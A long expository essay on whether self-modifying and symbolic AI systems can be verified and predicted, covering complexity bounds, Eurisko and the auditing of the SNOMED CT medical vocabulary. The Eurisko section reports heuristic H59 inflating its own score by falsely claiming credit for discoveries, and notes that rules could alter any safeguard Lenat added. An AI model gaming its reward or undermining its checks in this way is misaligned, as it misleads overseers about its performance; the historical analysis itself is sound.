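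The smallest structure of this kind for the five-state machine contains more than 47 million moments. Nobody knows whether one exists for Antihydra. A computer can search finite structures in order of size and will eventually find a counterexample if one exists, but otherwise the search never ends.

However, this theorem too rules out only a method that works for all cases. The statement about dots and arrows covers every finite structure, and its proof took one sentence. A designer may likewise be able to prove that a particular system is safe on any finite hardware.

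Trakhtenbrot's theorem also has little bearing on a system that modifies itself within a fixed amount of memory. Every possible version must fit in that memory, so there are only finitely many, and an exhaustive check of the whole machine would cover them all. The theorem becomes relevant only if the system can keep moving to larger hardware without limit.

### Checking one finite system after October 2026

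Checking one finite system exhaustively can still take far too long. Gumbau Mezquita argues that in the worst case the problem is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows as a fixed power of the input's size. Most researchers believe, but nobody has proved, that some of these problems cannot be solved in *polynomial time*, meaning time that grows as a fixed power of the input's size. If so, no method can check all finite systems in polynomial time.

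The paper also states that, under the same assumption, some cases have no subexponential method. This does not follow, because a running time can exceed every polynomial and still grow more slowly than an exponential. Ruling out subexponential methods requires a stronger assumption, and the best-known such assumption turned out to be false in October 2026.

That assumption concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true at once. Each condition joins at most three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or", as in "*a* or *b* or not *c*". Engineers often check finite systems by translating them into problems of this kind. The variables represent the system's memory at each step, and the conditions can all be true only if the system can reach a forbidden state.

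With *n* variables there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes an algorithm from OpenAI that solves 3-SAT in about 2 to the power of *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*) steps, ignoring constant factors in the exponent. This exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, so for large enough *n* it falls below *cn* for every positive *c*, which contradicts the hypothesis. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterward.

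Some results about program checking relied on ETH. *Fine-Grained Complexity of Safety Verification* (Chini, Meyer and Saivasan, 2018) gives an algorithm for deciding whether a program's leader can ever reach an unsafe state when it shares one memory cell with any number of identical contributors. If the leader has *L* states and the cell can hold *D* values, the algorithm takes roughly (*L*(*D* + 1))<sup>*LD*</sup> × *D*<sup>*D*</sup> steps. The paper also uses ETH to argue that the exponent of any algorithm for this problem must grow at least as fast as √(*LD*) × log(*LD*). That argument has lost its support, as have the lower bounds in *On the Complexity of Bounded Context Switching* (2016), which concern programs whose parts hand control to one another a limited number of times.

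The new algorithms do not change the broader hardness result for the leader problem. Chini and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the problem is NP-complete when the leader and contributors have finitely many states. A polynomial-time method for the problem would therefore give one for 3-SAT and prove that P = NP, which the new algorithms do not come close to doing.

The bounds that relied on ETH may also still be true, as Computational Complexity pointed out, since refuting an assumption doesn't refute everything derived from it. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recovered many of these bounds in slightly weaker form from the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis, which allows an exponent slightly below *n*, such as *n*/log *n*, but not a smaller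 fixed power, such as *n*<sup>0.99</sup>. The paper's method would probably recover the bound for the leader problem too, though without the logarithm.

Molter's *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) used another surviving assumption to recover several bounds with the logarithm nearly intact. The assumption is that, for any algorithm that finds *k* points in a network that are all connected to one another, the exponent on the network's size in the running time must grow with *k*. Chini and colleagues used the same assumption to show that a small *L* alone, or a small *D* alone, is unlikely to make the leader problem easy.

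| Claim | Unproved assumption | Status after the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm verifies all programs | none | proved |
| No algorithm verifies all statements about finite structures | none | proved |
| Chess on an *n*-by-*n* board takes exponential time | none | proved |
| No polynomial-time method checks all finite systems | P ≠ PSPACE | still plausible |
| No polynomial-time method solves the leader problem | P ≠ NP | still plausible |
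| The exponent for the leader problem is at least about √(*LD*) × log(*LD*) | ETH | lost its support |

Results that need no unproved assumption, like the one for chess, are rare. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) says that proving such lower bounds for general computers is far beyond current techniques, and that the refutation is a reminder of the value of such bounds.

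The refutation has not made any practical check faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2<sup>266</sup>).

Even for inputs that large, translating a problem into 3-SAT can add more running time than the new algorithm saves. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples of problems where the chosen points in a network must form a connected group. The natural translation needs about *n* log *n* variables for *n* points, which cancels the gain. Translations of program runs have a similar problem, because they need a variable for each bit of memory at each step. A system with 100 bits of memory has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, but describing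 1,000 steps of a run takes at least 100,000 variables.

All these bounds concern the worst cases as systems grow. Chini and colleagues note that verification tools often do much better on industrial programs than worst-case theory suggests. An auditor therefore can't infer from any of these bounds that a particular system is hard to check.

### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also asks whether a safe system will still be safe after it modifies itself. The paper represents self-modification as a fixed procedure that turns any program into its next version. A program is *stable* if it and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. If the next version's behavior depends only on what the current program does, not on how it is written, stability is a semantic property. Rice's theorem then implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is stable, unless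 all programs are stable or none are.

In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input. The procedure turns each program into one that gives no answer for any input except possibly 0. A program that never answers is unsafe and stays unsafe, so it is stable. A program that repeats its input is safe but becomes unsafe, so it is not stable. Therefore, no algorithm can determine which programs are stable under this procedure.

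Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a program *already known to be safe* will have a safe next version, but the paper's example contradicts this. The procedure in the example makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right for every program known to be safe. Stability is undecidable in the example only because no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary current version is safe.

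The conclusion is true of some other procedures. Every program's text can be written as a number. Suppose a procedure produces a next version that, before giving any answer, works out what the current program prints for input 0 and runs the program whose text that number represents. A current program that prints the same number for every input is safe. But its next version is safe only if the program with that number halts, and no algorithm can determine this for every number.

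Designers can avoid such procedures by restricting how a system may change. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a system limited to a small, fixed set of changes can fall outside the theorem, though it loses some capacity for self-improvement. But Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing.

The counter program shows that this claim is too strong. Suppose it swaps its doubling and subtracting rules after every run. Starting from 5 each time, it prints 17, 7, 17, 7 and so on, so its behavior never settles. But neither version will ever print a multiple of 3 unless it starts from one, because the divisibility argument holds whichever way the rules are arranged. Designers can certify a self-modifying system this way only if they prove that every change they permit preserves the property.

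## Eurisko: a program that rewrote its own rules

Douglas Lenat of Stanford University conceived Eurisko in 1976 and worked on it into the early 1980s. The program could add rules, edit copies of existing ones and delete those that did badly. A designer can check both versions of the counter program that swaps two of its rules after every run, but nobody could list every version of Eurisko. No algorithm can decide for every self-modifying program whether it will stay safe, but people may still learn a lot about a particular program by reading its rules as they change.

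Lenat's previous program, AM, looked for interesting mathematical concepts by modifying short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. It used *heuristics*, rules of thumb about what is worth trying, to guide its search. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) attributes AM's eventual failure to its inability to find new heuristics for the new areas it reached. He built Eurisko to look for new heuristics as well as new concepts.

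Lenat kept Eurisko's source code private, so for decades outsiders had to rely mostly on his papers. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the code turned up in SAILDART, an archive of old Stanford files, after Lenat died in 2023. The archive also holds logs of Eurisko's runs, which readers can use to check some of what he wrote. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 gives instructions for running the code today. *Executable Archaeology* (2026) likewise restores and runs the original code of the Logic Theorist, a theorem prover from 1956.

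### Units, Worth and the agenda

Eurisko stored everything it worked with, from prime numbers to its own heuristics, as *units*. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* likens a unit to a box containing labeled *slots* of information. Lenat (1981), the log of a run on March 20 of that year, includes these slots from one heuristic:

| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
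| IsA | heuristic, operation |
| Abbrev | "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage" |
| Worth | 700 |
| IfFinishedWorkingOnTask | code that looks for units that have produced several others, none of which has had any use |
| ThenDeleteOldConcepts | code that deletes such a unit if its Worth has fallen to 175 or less |

Worth was a score from 0 to 1,000 for how useful a unit had been. It affected which tasks the program did first and, as this heuristic shows, which units survived.

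The program took its work from an *agenda*, a list of proposed tasks in order of priority. Each task specified a unit, a slot to work on, the reasons for the task, and the heuristic to credit. In the March 20 run, heuristic H7 created a task to find examples of perfect squares, with a priority of 825. The program had no recorded results of squaring numbers, so H10 created a task to collect some, with a priority of 824. After collecting 200, the program returned to the first task and found 200 perfect squares.

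Heuristics could change any unit, including other heuristics. Lenat wrote the control strategy as units so that the program could improve it, but he reported that its attempts always caused bugs.

Lenat at first gave each heuristic two slots for code, IF and THEN, each often more than a page long. When the program edited these, the results were almost always useless. He gradually divided the code among dozens of specialized slots, which cut the average entry from 60 lines to 3, and the program's edits began to produce a high proportion of working heuristics. Shorter entries are also easier for people to read, so the change that made Eurisko's rules easier to understand also made it easier for the program to replace them.

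### How the program changed H12

Eurisko tested whether a heuristic applied in two stages, with a quick check of whether it might be relevant and then a slower check of whether it really was. Lenat described what happened when the program tried to improve a heuristic called H12:

1. The program had used H12 many times. Another heuristic recommended generalizing any operation with a long record of success, so the program put a task on the agenda to generalize H12.
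2. When the program reached that task, a third heuristic found that the word AND joined the conditions in H12's quick check. It made a copy, H12′, with OR in place of AND.
3. H12′ passed the quick check much more often than H12, but it passed the slower check no more often and saved no noticeable time.
4. The program deleted H12′ and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in any condition of a heuristic. Another prohibited generalizing the quick check at all, and a third prohibited changing the main connecting word in any slot.
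5. Most of these were probably too strict, so the program followed each one only some of the time and kept records of how it did. In the end it kept the first and a variant of the second.

Each step is easy to follow afterward. A careful reader might have predicted the failure in step 3, since loosening the first of two checks achieves little if the second still rejects the extra cases. But it would have been much harder to predict that the program would choose H12, or that the lasting result would be a ban on a certain kind of edit to every other heuristic. Those outcomes depended on the agenda and the record of each rule's past performance, neither of which is in the text of H12.

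### Behavior that Lenat and others did not foresee

Lenat's best-known test of Eurisko was a tournament of *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The game's designers had modeled it on a computer and concluded that about 20 enormous ships made the best fleet. Lenat started Eurisko with a similar fleet. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles, and wrote new design heuristics based on the winners. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. This fleet won the 1981 national tournament. The organizers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast ships with no armor.

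Much of Eurisko's success came from loopholes in the game's rules. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so a ship with 99 people was left with 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and put 101 people on them, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. The rules filled more than a hundred pages and left little to interpretation, yet the people who wrote them had not foreseen this loophole.

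Lenat also influenced the result. Every morning he went through the night's work, deleted heuristics he thought wrong or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win, though he said the program had come up with all the innovative designs. Eurisko's rules were readable partly because Lenat kept selecting the ones he understood.

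The most famous surprise was H59, a heuristic that the program had written. Its Worth quickly rose almost to the maximum, and Lenat and his colleagues were excited. They examined the heuristic but "could not understand at first" what made it so good. When they monitored it closely as the program ran, they saw that whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

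By Lenat's account, the team had to watch the rule run as well as read it, and they found the cause only after the score had misled them. The rule simply added a name to a list, which mattered because another part of the system turned credit into Worth. The explicit list of discoverers must still have made the cause easier to recognize, and people sometimes tell this story as an example of the advantages of readable rules.

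Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because any heuristic could modify the program's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not change it. If that protection worked, it allowed a useful property prediction that no heuristic the program wrote would alter the protected part. A person could confirm this by checking how the program controlled access to that code, without reading any of the heuristics. The protection would not rule out other ways of gaining undeserved credit unless the protected code also checked every claim of discovery.

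On another occasion the program wrote a heuristic for deleting all machine-written heuristics. The new heuristic was also machine-written, and the program happened to delete it among the first, which ended the problem. Anyone reading the rule could have predicted that it would eventually lead to its own deletion, but how many other rules were deleted first depended on the order in which the program went through them.

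### What the recovered logs show

The second surviving log, SAILDART (1981), records a run on March 29 and shows the effects of small edits like these. H1 was a heuristic that looked for narrower versions of any operation that had a few valuable results and many poor ones. The program applied H1 to H1 itself and made five edited copies. In the first, it changed one word in the code that adds tasks to the agenda, from "Specializations" to "SubSlots". Only slots can have subslots, not heuristics, so the copy would sometimes propose tasks that made no sense.

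The program made the edit in task 18, but it had no effect for more than 200 tasks. In task 233 the program turned to H19, a heuristic that deletes duplicate units. H1 and three of its copies each printed the same message, announcing a new task to find specializations of H19. Three of the four had proposed that task, but the edited copy had proposed finding subslots of H19. The program attempted this in task 240, and the two follow-up tasks found nothing. The edit had changed what the rule did but not the explanation it printed, so someone who relied on the message would have been wrong about what the rule did next.

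Another edit raised a rule's score without changing what the rule did. In task 251, the program copied H19, changed the copy's Worth from 150 to 814, and described this as generalizing the rule. H19 identified the copy as a duplicate to destroy, but the program still carried out its next task, which was to look for uses of the copy and had a priority of 758. Tasks of that kind for H19's other copies had a priority of about 426. The difference of about 332 is half the increase in Worth, as one would expect if the program averaged the copy's Worth with another number.

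The program could also redirect credit by accident. In task 278 it copied H5, whose code credited H5 for the tasks it proposed, and replaced that name with H5-1, the name of a different copy. H5-1 would therefore get credit for tasks that the new rule proposed. This makes Lenat's story about H59 more believable, because the program's ordinary edits could change which rule got credit. It doesn't establish how H59 arose, and H59 does not appear in either log.

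All of these edits are short, and the log shows the new code, so a patient reader could have noticed each one. From the first edit, the reader could have predicted that the copy would propose a senseless task if it ever applied to a heuristic. The reader would have had to follow the whole agenda up to task 240 to predict that it would happen there.

### Labels that do no work

Eurisko began with units that people had written and named. A symbolic system with general intelligence would have to learn most of what it knew, because nobody could write down enough facts about the world. Its rules might then be much harder to understand than Lenat's.

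John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that people overestimate how well they understand even small symbolic models. His example was a causal diagram of the kind Judea Pearl uses. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The labels make the diagram seem clear, but the calculations don't use them. The same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If the labels were random strings, the model would calculate the same results, but a reader would have little idea what it was about.

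For Wentworth, interpreting a system means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. A node labeled "tree" may not reliably represent trees, and he argued that people are no better at checking this than at checking what an artificial neuron represents. Neural networks at least have no labels to give people a false sense of understanding.

In the March 29 log, Eurisko scrambled the English summary of H4, "Plan to gather empirical data about new concepts", into a string of repeated words. It then judged the new unit indistinguishable from an existing one and marked it for destruction. Its test for duplicates ignored the summary, which helped people understand the rule. The label "Worth" was more misleading, since H59's Worth measured its success at claiming credit.

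Lenat was aware of the problem. He pointed out that an entry giving the size of ships as large could mean that every ship is large, that there are many ships, or that the units describing ships take up a lot of memory, among other things. He used separate units and slots to distinguish these meanings. The unit for energy guns, for example, had a Worth of 100, which measured how useful the guns were on ships, and a MyWorth of 400, which measured how useful the unit had been to Eurisko. The separate names removed an ambiguity only for readers who knew what he meant by them.

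Wentworth's argument is mainly about reading. Replacing the labels does not make the output harder to calculate or invalidate a proof about the rules. The argument affects prediction when people want to know something about the world. If someone has connected the "sprinkler" input to the garden lights by mistake, a reader can still predict that the program will report a wet sidewalk when that input is on, but the sidewalk may be dry.

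He overstates his case when he says that people can check labels equally well in both kinds of system. When a programmer names an input and connects it to a sensor, someone can inspect the connection or ask the programmer. A node that a system learned from data has no such record, whether the system is symbolic or neural.

### Five parameters or a trillion

In his reply to Wentworth, Steven Byrnes accepted the point about labels but objected to the title. He thought that a probabilistic program that solves a problem with five unlabeled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000. If the numbers were a trillion and a quadrillion, the smaller system might still be easier in some literal sense, but people would understand neither. Today's probabilistic programs typically have a handful of parameters that people can interpret, but Byrnes expected one with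 general intelligence to have billions of unlabeled nodes and connections inferred from data.

The reply is right about reading. But size is only part of what makes prediction difficult. The amount of computation behind an output also matters, as Antihydra shows.

### Short algorithms that learn complicated things

One response to Byrnes is that people could understand the learning algorithm even if they could not read everything it learned. Cole Wyeth questioned the value of that understanding in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025). Wyeth thought that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. Wyeth called the essay speculation with scattered mathematical support.

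Part of that support is a theorem by the computer scientist Shane Legg. He proved, roughly, that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The reasoning resembles the proof about Contrary. Given any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, someone can write another that runs the predictor and always outputs the opposite digit. The predictor is wrong every time, even though the program producing the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor.

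The theorem shows that no simple predictor can learn every sequence of moderate complexity. But a useful system does not have to learn all of them, so the theorem does not prove that its knowledge must be unreadable. Wyeth's comparison with language models is more persuasive, because there a fairly simple training algorithm produces a very complicated model.

A comment under the essay illustrates the difficulty with the fact that tires are usually black. If programmers write all such facts into the source code, the code will be extremely complicated because the world is complicated. Otherwise the program has to learn them, and a short, clear learning algorithm does not make the learned content clear. GPT-3, an early large language model, already had a fairly simple learning algorithm.

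This matters for predicting a system's actions, because its output depends on what it has learned as well as how it learns. It matters less for predicting some other properties. For example, if every version of a program must pass its output through a fixed filter, people can predict that the filter will apply without reading what the program has learned. Another commenter similarly said that a well-understood design can rule out particular failures, but that ruling out all of them is much harder.

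### Learning rules instead of weights

Learned content does not have to take the form of numerical weights. In *inductive logic programming* (ILP), a system learns logical rules from positive and negative examples, together with background knowledge that people supply. Suppose an ILP system learns two rules for identifying toxic molecules:

1. A molecule is toxic if it contains a nitro group.
2. A molecule is toxic if it has a ring with a chlorine atom attached.

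A chemist who finds the second rule unreliable can delete it. Because neither rule contains "not", deleting one can only make the system flag fewer molecules. A neural network usually has no single part to delete. Engineers can train it further on corrected examples, but they have little control over what else changes.

People can also check whether the rules guarantee a property, such as that every flagged molecule contains nitrogen or chlorine. If the system flagged a molecule with neither, the first rule could not be responsible, because a nitro group contains nitrogen, and neither could the second, because it requires chlorine. The property therefore holds for every possible molecule. Computers can do this kind of check by assuming the property is false and looking for a contradiction with the rules. In the worst case, checking is hard for both logic programs and neural networks, but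 it is often easy in practice for programs in restricted logical languages.

These advantages make the system easier to predict, and they do not depend on the labels. Renaming "toxic" throughout the examples and background knowledge would change only that name in the learned rules. However, some ILP systems invent their own concepts, and a reader has to work out from the definitions what, if anything, these refer to. The rules also have to be few enough to follow.

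It is harder to predict which rules an ILP system will learn. Changing one example from positive to negative can produce a completely different program, and in some systems even the order of the examples affects which rules the search finds first. Each learning step is a symbolic operation, such as removing one condition from a rule, but nobody can realistically follow thousands of them. The guarantees come from checking the finished rules, so people have to check again whenever the system learns new ones.

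ILP also works best where the data already consists of neat symbols, such as atoms and the bonds between them. It does much worse than neural networks on most tasks where people have trouble writing down the relevant concepts, such as image recognition. Engineers can combine the two by having a neural network turn images into symbols and an ILP system learn rules about them. They could still edit and check the rules, but a proof about "chlorine" would apply to real molecules only if the network recognized chlorine correctly.

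## SNOMED CT: auditing a large medical knowledge base

SNOMED CT is a medical-records vocabulary used in more than 80 countries. Human editors write its definitions as logical statements, whereas Eurisko rewrote itself. A program called a *classifier* then works out what follows from the statements. It reaches the same conclusions whatever order it uses them in, and it always finishes in a reasonable time. Yet the January 2005 edition implied that every amputation of a finger was an amputation of a hand.

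The December 2025 edition of SNOMED CT has more than 378,000 *concepts*, such as diseases, procedures and parts of the body (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026, *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*). They form a hierarchy in which each concept comes under one or more broader ones. Researchers rely on this hierarchy to select patients (*Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*). For example, a search for heart disease should also return patients whose records mention only myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. If a concept is in the wrong place in the hierarchy, the search returns the wrong patients.

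### A logic with a fast algorithm

A *description logic* is a formal language for defining concepts and the relations between them. SNOMED CT uses a variant of EL, a small description logic. An EL definition can join conditions with "and" and can require a relation to something of a given kind, as in "an inflammation located in some heart structure". It cannot use "or" or "not".

An *inclusion* is a statement that everything under one concept also comes under another, such as "every myocarditis is a heart disease". Editors state some inclusions and the classifier derives the rest. Without the classifier, editors would have to place each new concept in the hierarchy by hand. Baader, Schulz and colleagues call this error-prone in *How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?*

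Baader, Brandt and Lutz (2005), in *Pushing the EL Envelope*, proved that a program can find every inclusion in polynomial time, even in a somewhat larger logic than EL. The program first breaks long definitions into short statements. For each concept it then keeps a list of everything that concept must be, starting with the concept itself, and it repeats four steps until none of them adds anything:

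1. If a concept's list contains A, and every A is a B, add B to the list.
2. If the list contains both A and B, and everything that is both is a C, add C.
3. If the list contains A, and every A has some relation to a B, record a link from the concept to B.
4. If the concept has a link to B, B's list contains C, and everything with that relation to a C is a D, add D to the concept's list.

With *n* concepts and *m* kinds of relation, there can be at most *n*² list entries and *mn*² links. Each step adds at least one of these and no step removes any, so the program must stop within (*m* + 1)*n*² steps. In practice the lists are short. The 2005 edition had more than five million inclusions, or about 13 per concept.

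Since no inference step removes anything, a new statement can add conclusions but not cancel them. To correct a wrong conclusion, an editor of SNOMED CT has to change or delete an existing statement, whereas McDermott could correct XCON by adding a more specific rule that fired first.

The reasoning is fast because the logic leaves some things out. Baader and colleagues showed that adding either "or" or "not" makes the worst case take exponential time. Like the result for chess on large boards, this doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. Adding unrestricted comparisons between chains of relations makes the problem undecidable. SNOMED CT is therefore a test of whether readable statements can still surprise people when the reasoning is fast and always gives an answer.

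### Four statements about a finger

The error about amputations needs only four statements, here in simplified form:

1. A finger amputation is an amputation whose site is a finger structure.
2. A hand amputation is an amputation whose site is a hand structure.
3. Every finger structure is a hand part.
4. Every hand part is a hand structure.

The classifier starts with finger amputation, which is an amputation with a link to finger structure (statement 1). A finger structure is a hand part and therefore a hand structure (statements 3 and 4). Any amputation whose site is a hand structure is a hand amputation (statement 2), so every finger amputation is a hand amputation.

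Each statement looks right, but the second contains the mistake. In SNOMED CT, "hand structure" means the whole hand or any part of it. Editors represent a body part with three concepts: the *structure*, the *entire* part, and its proper *parts*. Seyed, Rector and colleagues explain in *Representation of Part-Whole Relationships in SNOMED CT* that medical language needs both the broad and the narrow meaning. An operation on a finger is an operation on the hand, but amputating a hand means removing all of it. Doctors make this distinction without thinking, but editors have to write it down for the classifier to use it.

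The three concepts also make up for EL's inability to state that a part of a part is a part of the whole. The classifier can get the same effect by following inclusions from finger structure up to hand structure. Editors want this effect for injuries. If "injury" replaces "amputation" in statements 1 and 2, the same reasoning leads to the correct conclusion that a finger injury is a hand injury.

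Changing "hand structure" to "entire hand" in statement 2 removes the false conclusion and leaves the one about injuries alone.

### Finding the statements responsible

A *justification* for a conclusion is a set of statements that implies the conclusion but would no longer imply it if any one statement were removed. Finding such a set is called *axiom pinpointing*. The simplest method leaves out one statement at a time and reruns the classifier. If the conclusion still follows, the program discards the statement. Otherwise, it puts the statement back.

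*Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+* (Baader and Suntisrivaraporn, 2008) places the four statements in a set of twelve. The other eight include the definitions of finger and hand injuries and some anatomy of the arm. The method makes twelve checks and discards those eight, leaving the four above.

The 2005 edition had 379,704 statements, and this method was still running after 24 hours on the real amputation error. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn made it practical by first discarding statements that could not contribute to the error. Their program starts from finger amputation and keeps a statement only if it has already reached every concept and relation in that statement's conditions. In the set of twelve, it reaches amputation, finger structure, hand part and hand structure, then continues to the upper limb. It never reaches injury, so it drops both injury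 definitions. It also drops two statements about finger anatomy, which leaves eight to check.

In SNOMED CT itself, this step took 0.04 seconds and left 57 statements. Finding the justification among them took another half second. It was the only justification for that conclusion, and it had six statements because the real definitions are more complicated than the simplified ones.

They also sampled 27,477 other inclusions. Finding a justification took about a second on average. Justifications averaged seven statements, and the largest had 36. Explaining a conclusion therefore usually takes little work, even in a knowledge base this large, provided the reader can follow the statements. Researchers have tested separately whether readers can. Removing a conclusion can take more work, because about a third of the sampled inclusions had more than one justification, and an editor has to break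 all of them.

A justification also doesn't show which of its statements is wrong. In the amputation example, deleting statement 3 or 4 would remove the false conclusion but also the correct one about injuries. To recognize that statement 2 is the wrong one, an editor has to know what doctors mean by amputating a hand.

### Getting the foot out of the pelvis

The best-known audit of SNOMED CT began with two practical projects that needed its hierarchy. In *Getting the foot out of the pelvis* (2011), Alan Rector, Sam Brandt and Thomas Schneider examined a subset of its concepts, covering the problems that clinicians record most often. They mainly checked the broader concepts above each one, because these are far fewer than the narrower concepts below it.

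When a broader concept looked wrong, the auditors traced it to its source. They then changed the suspected cause, ran the classifier again, and checked that the change had the intended effects and no others. In many cases they could not have found the cause without the classifier.

They found serious problems with some of the most common diagnoses, and most of the problems were systematic:

| Wrong or missing conclusion | Modeling habit behind it |
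|---|---|
| Diabetes is a disorder of the abdomen | Giving a hormonal disorder the site of the organ that secretes the hormone |
| High blood pressure is a soft tissue disorder | Giving a disorder of the whole circulation a specific site, and counting blood vessels as soft tissue |
| The arteries of the foot are in the abdomen | Misusing the structure, entire and part concepts |
| A nerve injury is a neuropathy | Using a name for functional nerve disorders to cover all nerve disorders |
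| Missing: a heart attack is an ischemic heart disease | Leaving definitions incomplete |

SNOMED CT misclassified diabetes as an abdominal disorder because its editors gave the site of diabetes as the pancreas, which is in the abdomen, and a disorder whose site is in the abdomen is an abdominal disorder. Each step is defensible, but diabetes affects the whole body, and a doctor looking for abdominal disorders would not expect to find it.

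Rector and his colleagues argued that such errors can do harm even if they lie several steps above the concepts that clinicians use and clinicians would ignore them, because software follows the logic literally. A doctor who looks up diabetes may never notice that it is classified as an abdominal disorder, but a program counting patients with abdominal disorders would include everyone with diabetes.

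The auditors did not recommend abandoning the description logic. It had spread the errors, but it also meant that correcting one root cause would usually fix similar errors throughout SNOMED CT. The audit had taken less than three person-months, and the auditors estimated that a small team could check the whole subset thoroughly in under two years. They acknowledged that their findings were not exhaustive and that experts did not agree on every point.

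### Repairs since 2011

The organization that owns SNOMED CT, now called SNOMED International, was still planning repairs five years later. In *IHTSDO-731 (artf222308) Issues with Site, Review disorders of blood vessels and nerves*, Dewenter (2016) discussed the errors about diabetes and high blood pressure, along with a similar error that classified embolism (a blockage in the bloodstream) as a soft tissue disorder. Embolism had 20 concepts directly below it and many more below those. Dewenter proposed moving embolism elsewhere in the hierarchy and estimated that, for the wider project, finding the affected concepts would take two person-months and developing the new definitions about three.

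It is debatable whether the conclusion about embolism is false. Dewenter called it wrong, but also cited a medical dictionary that counts blood vessels as soft tissue, which would make a disorder of the blood vessels a soft tissue disorder. The answer depends on what "soft tissue" means. Dewenter listed three meanings: a category of tumors, a site for disorders outside the bones, and whatever a medical image shows apart from bone and teeth. A classifier cannot determine which meaning an editor intended.

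SNOMED International kept the system that produced the amputation error. Its *Anatomical Concept Model*, based on the January 2026 editorial guide, still represents anatomy with structure, entire and part concepts. Seyed and colleagues had described several alternatives. One uses "or" to define a heart disease as a disease of the heart or of some part of it, but the version they tested was the slowest of their designs in every classifier they tried.

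Another alternative stays within the fast logics and uses two relations. One is for a disorder or procedure located somewhere in a body part, and the other is for one that involves the entire part. Only the first carries over from a part to the whole. This makes the distinction easier to see, but editors still have to choose the right relation. If they gave hand amputation the first one, the classifier would again conclude that a finger amputation is a hand amputation.

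It is hard to establish how many false inclusions editors have corrected. Based on counts from Lee and colleagues, editors had withdrawn about 144,000 concepts for a recorded reason by December 2025, including 38,888 duplicates, 32,800 ambiguous concepts and 2,545 with technical errors. But editors record no reason when they withdraw a relationship between concepts, so the figures do not show how many relationships they withdrew because a conclusion was false.

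The editing process now makes unexpected conclusions easier to notice. When someone reviews an edit, SNOMED International's software shows both the concepts the editor changed and the changes the classifier inferred from the edit. A reviewer can then stop an unwanted inclusion before publication, but only if they recognize it as wrong. SNOMED International also has more than 200 automated checks for each release. These mainly test whether the files follow its technical and editorial rules, and a false inclusion can follow all of those rules.

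### Where suspicion comes from

Pinpointing starts with a conclusion that someone already doubts. SNOMED International publishes the statements in a standard format, described in its *SNOMED CT OWL Reference Set Specification*, so anyone can obtain them. A classifier can then list everything they imply. But reading five million inclusions at ten seconds each would take a person more than a year and a half without a break.

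The error produces no contradiction, because statements in plain EL can never contradict one another. All of them, including the four about amputation, are true in a world containing a single thing that comes under every concept and has every relation to itself. In the larger logic that Baader, Brandt and Lutz studied, an editor can state that nothing is both a finger amputation and a hand amputation. The classifier would then infer that finger amputations cannot exist, which would expose the error, and the reasoning would still take only polynomial time. But an editor would need to have the mistake in mind already to think of adding that statement.

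Some auditors have compared SNOMED CT with an independent standard to find suspicious places without knowing in advance what to look for. *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT* (Héja, Surján and Varga, 2008) compared it with DOLCE, a formal theory of the most general kinds of things. The comparison found errors in the hierarchy, including places where editors had treated a part of something as a kind of that thing.

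Zhang and Bodenreider (2009), in *Large-scale, Exhaustive Lattice-based Structural Auditing of SNOMED CT*, used the purely structural standard that any two concepts in a well-formed hierarchy should share a single closest broader concept. They checked every pair automatically, and the share that failed ranged from 0 to 1.66 percent across SNOMED CT's 19 hierarchies. *Dissimilarities in the Logical Modeling of Apparently Similar Concepts in SNOMED CT* compared procedures with similar names, which should have similar definitions, and flagged 30 percent of the 60 randomly chosen sets it examined.

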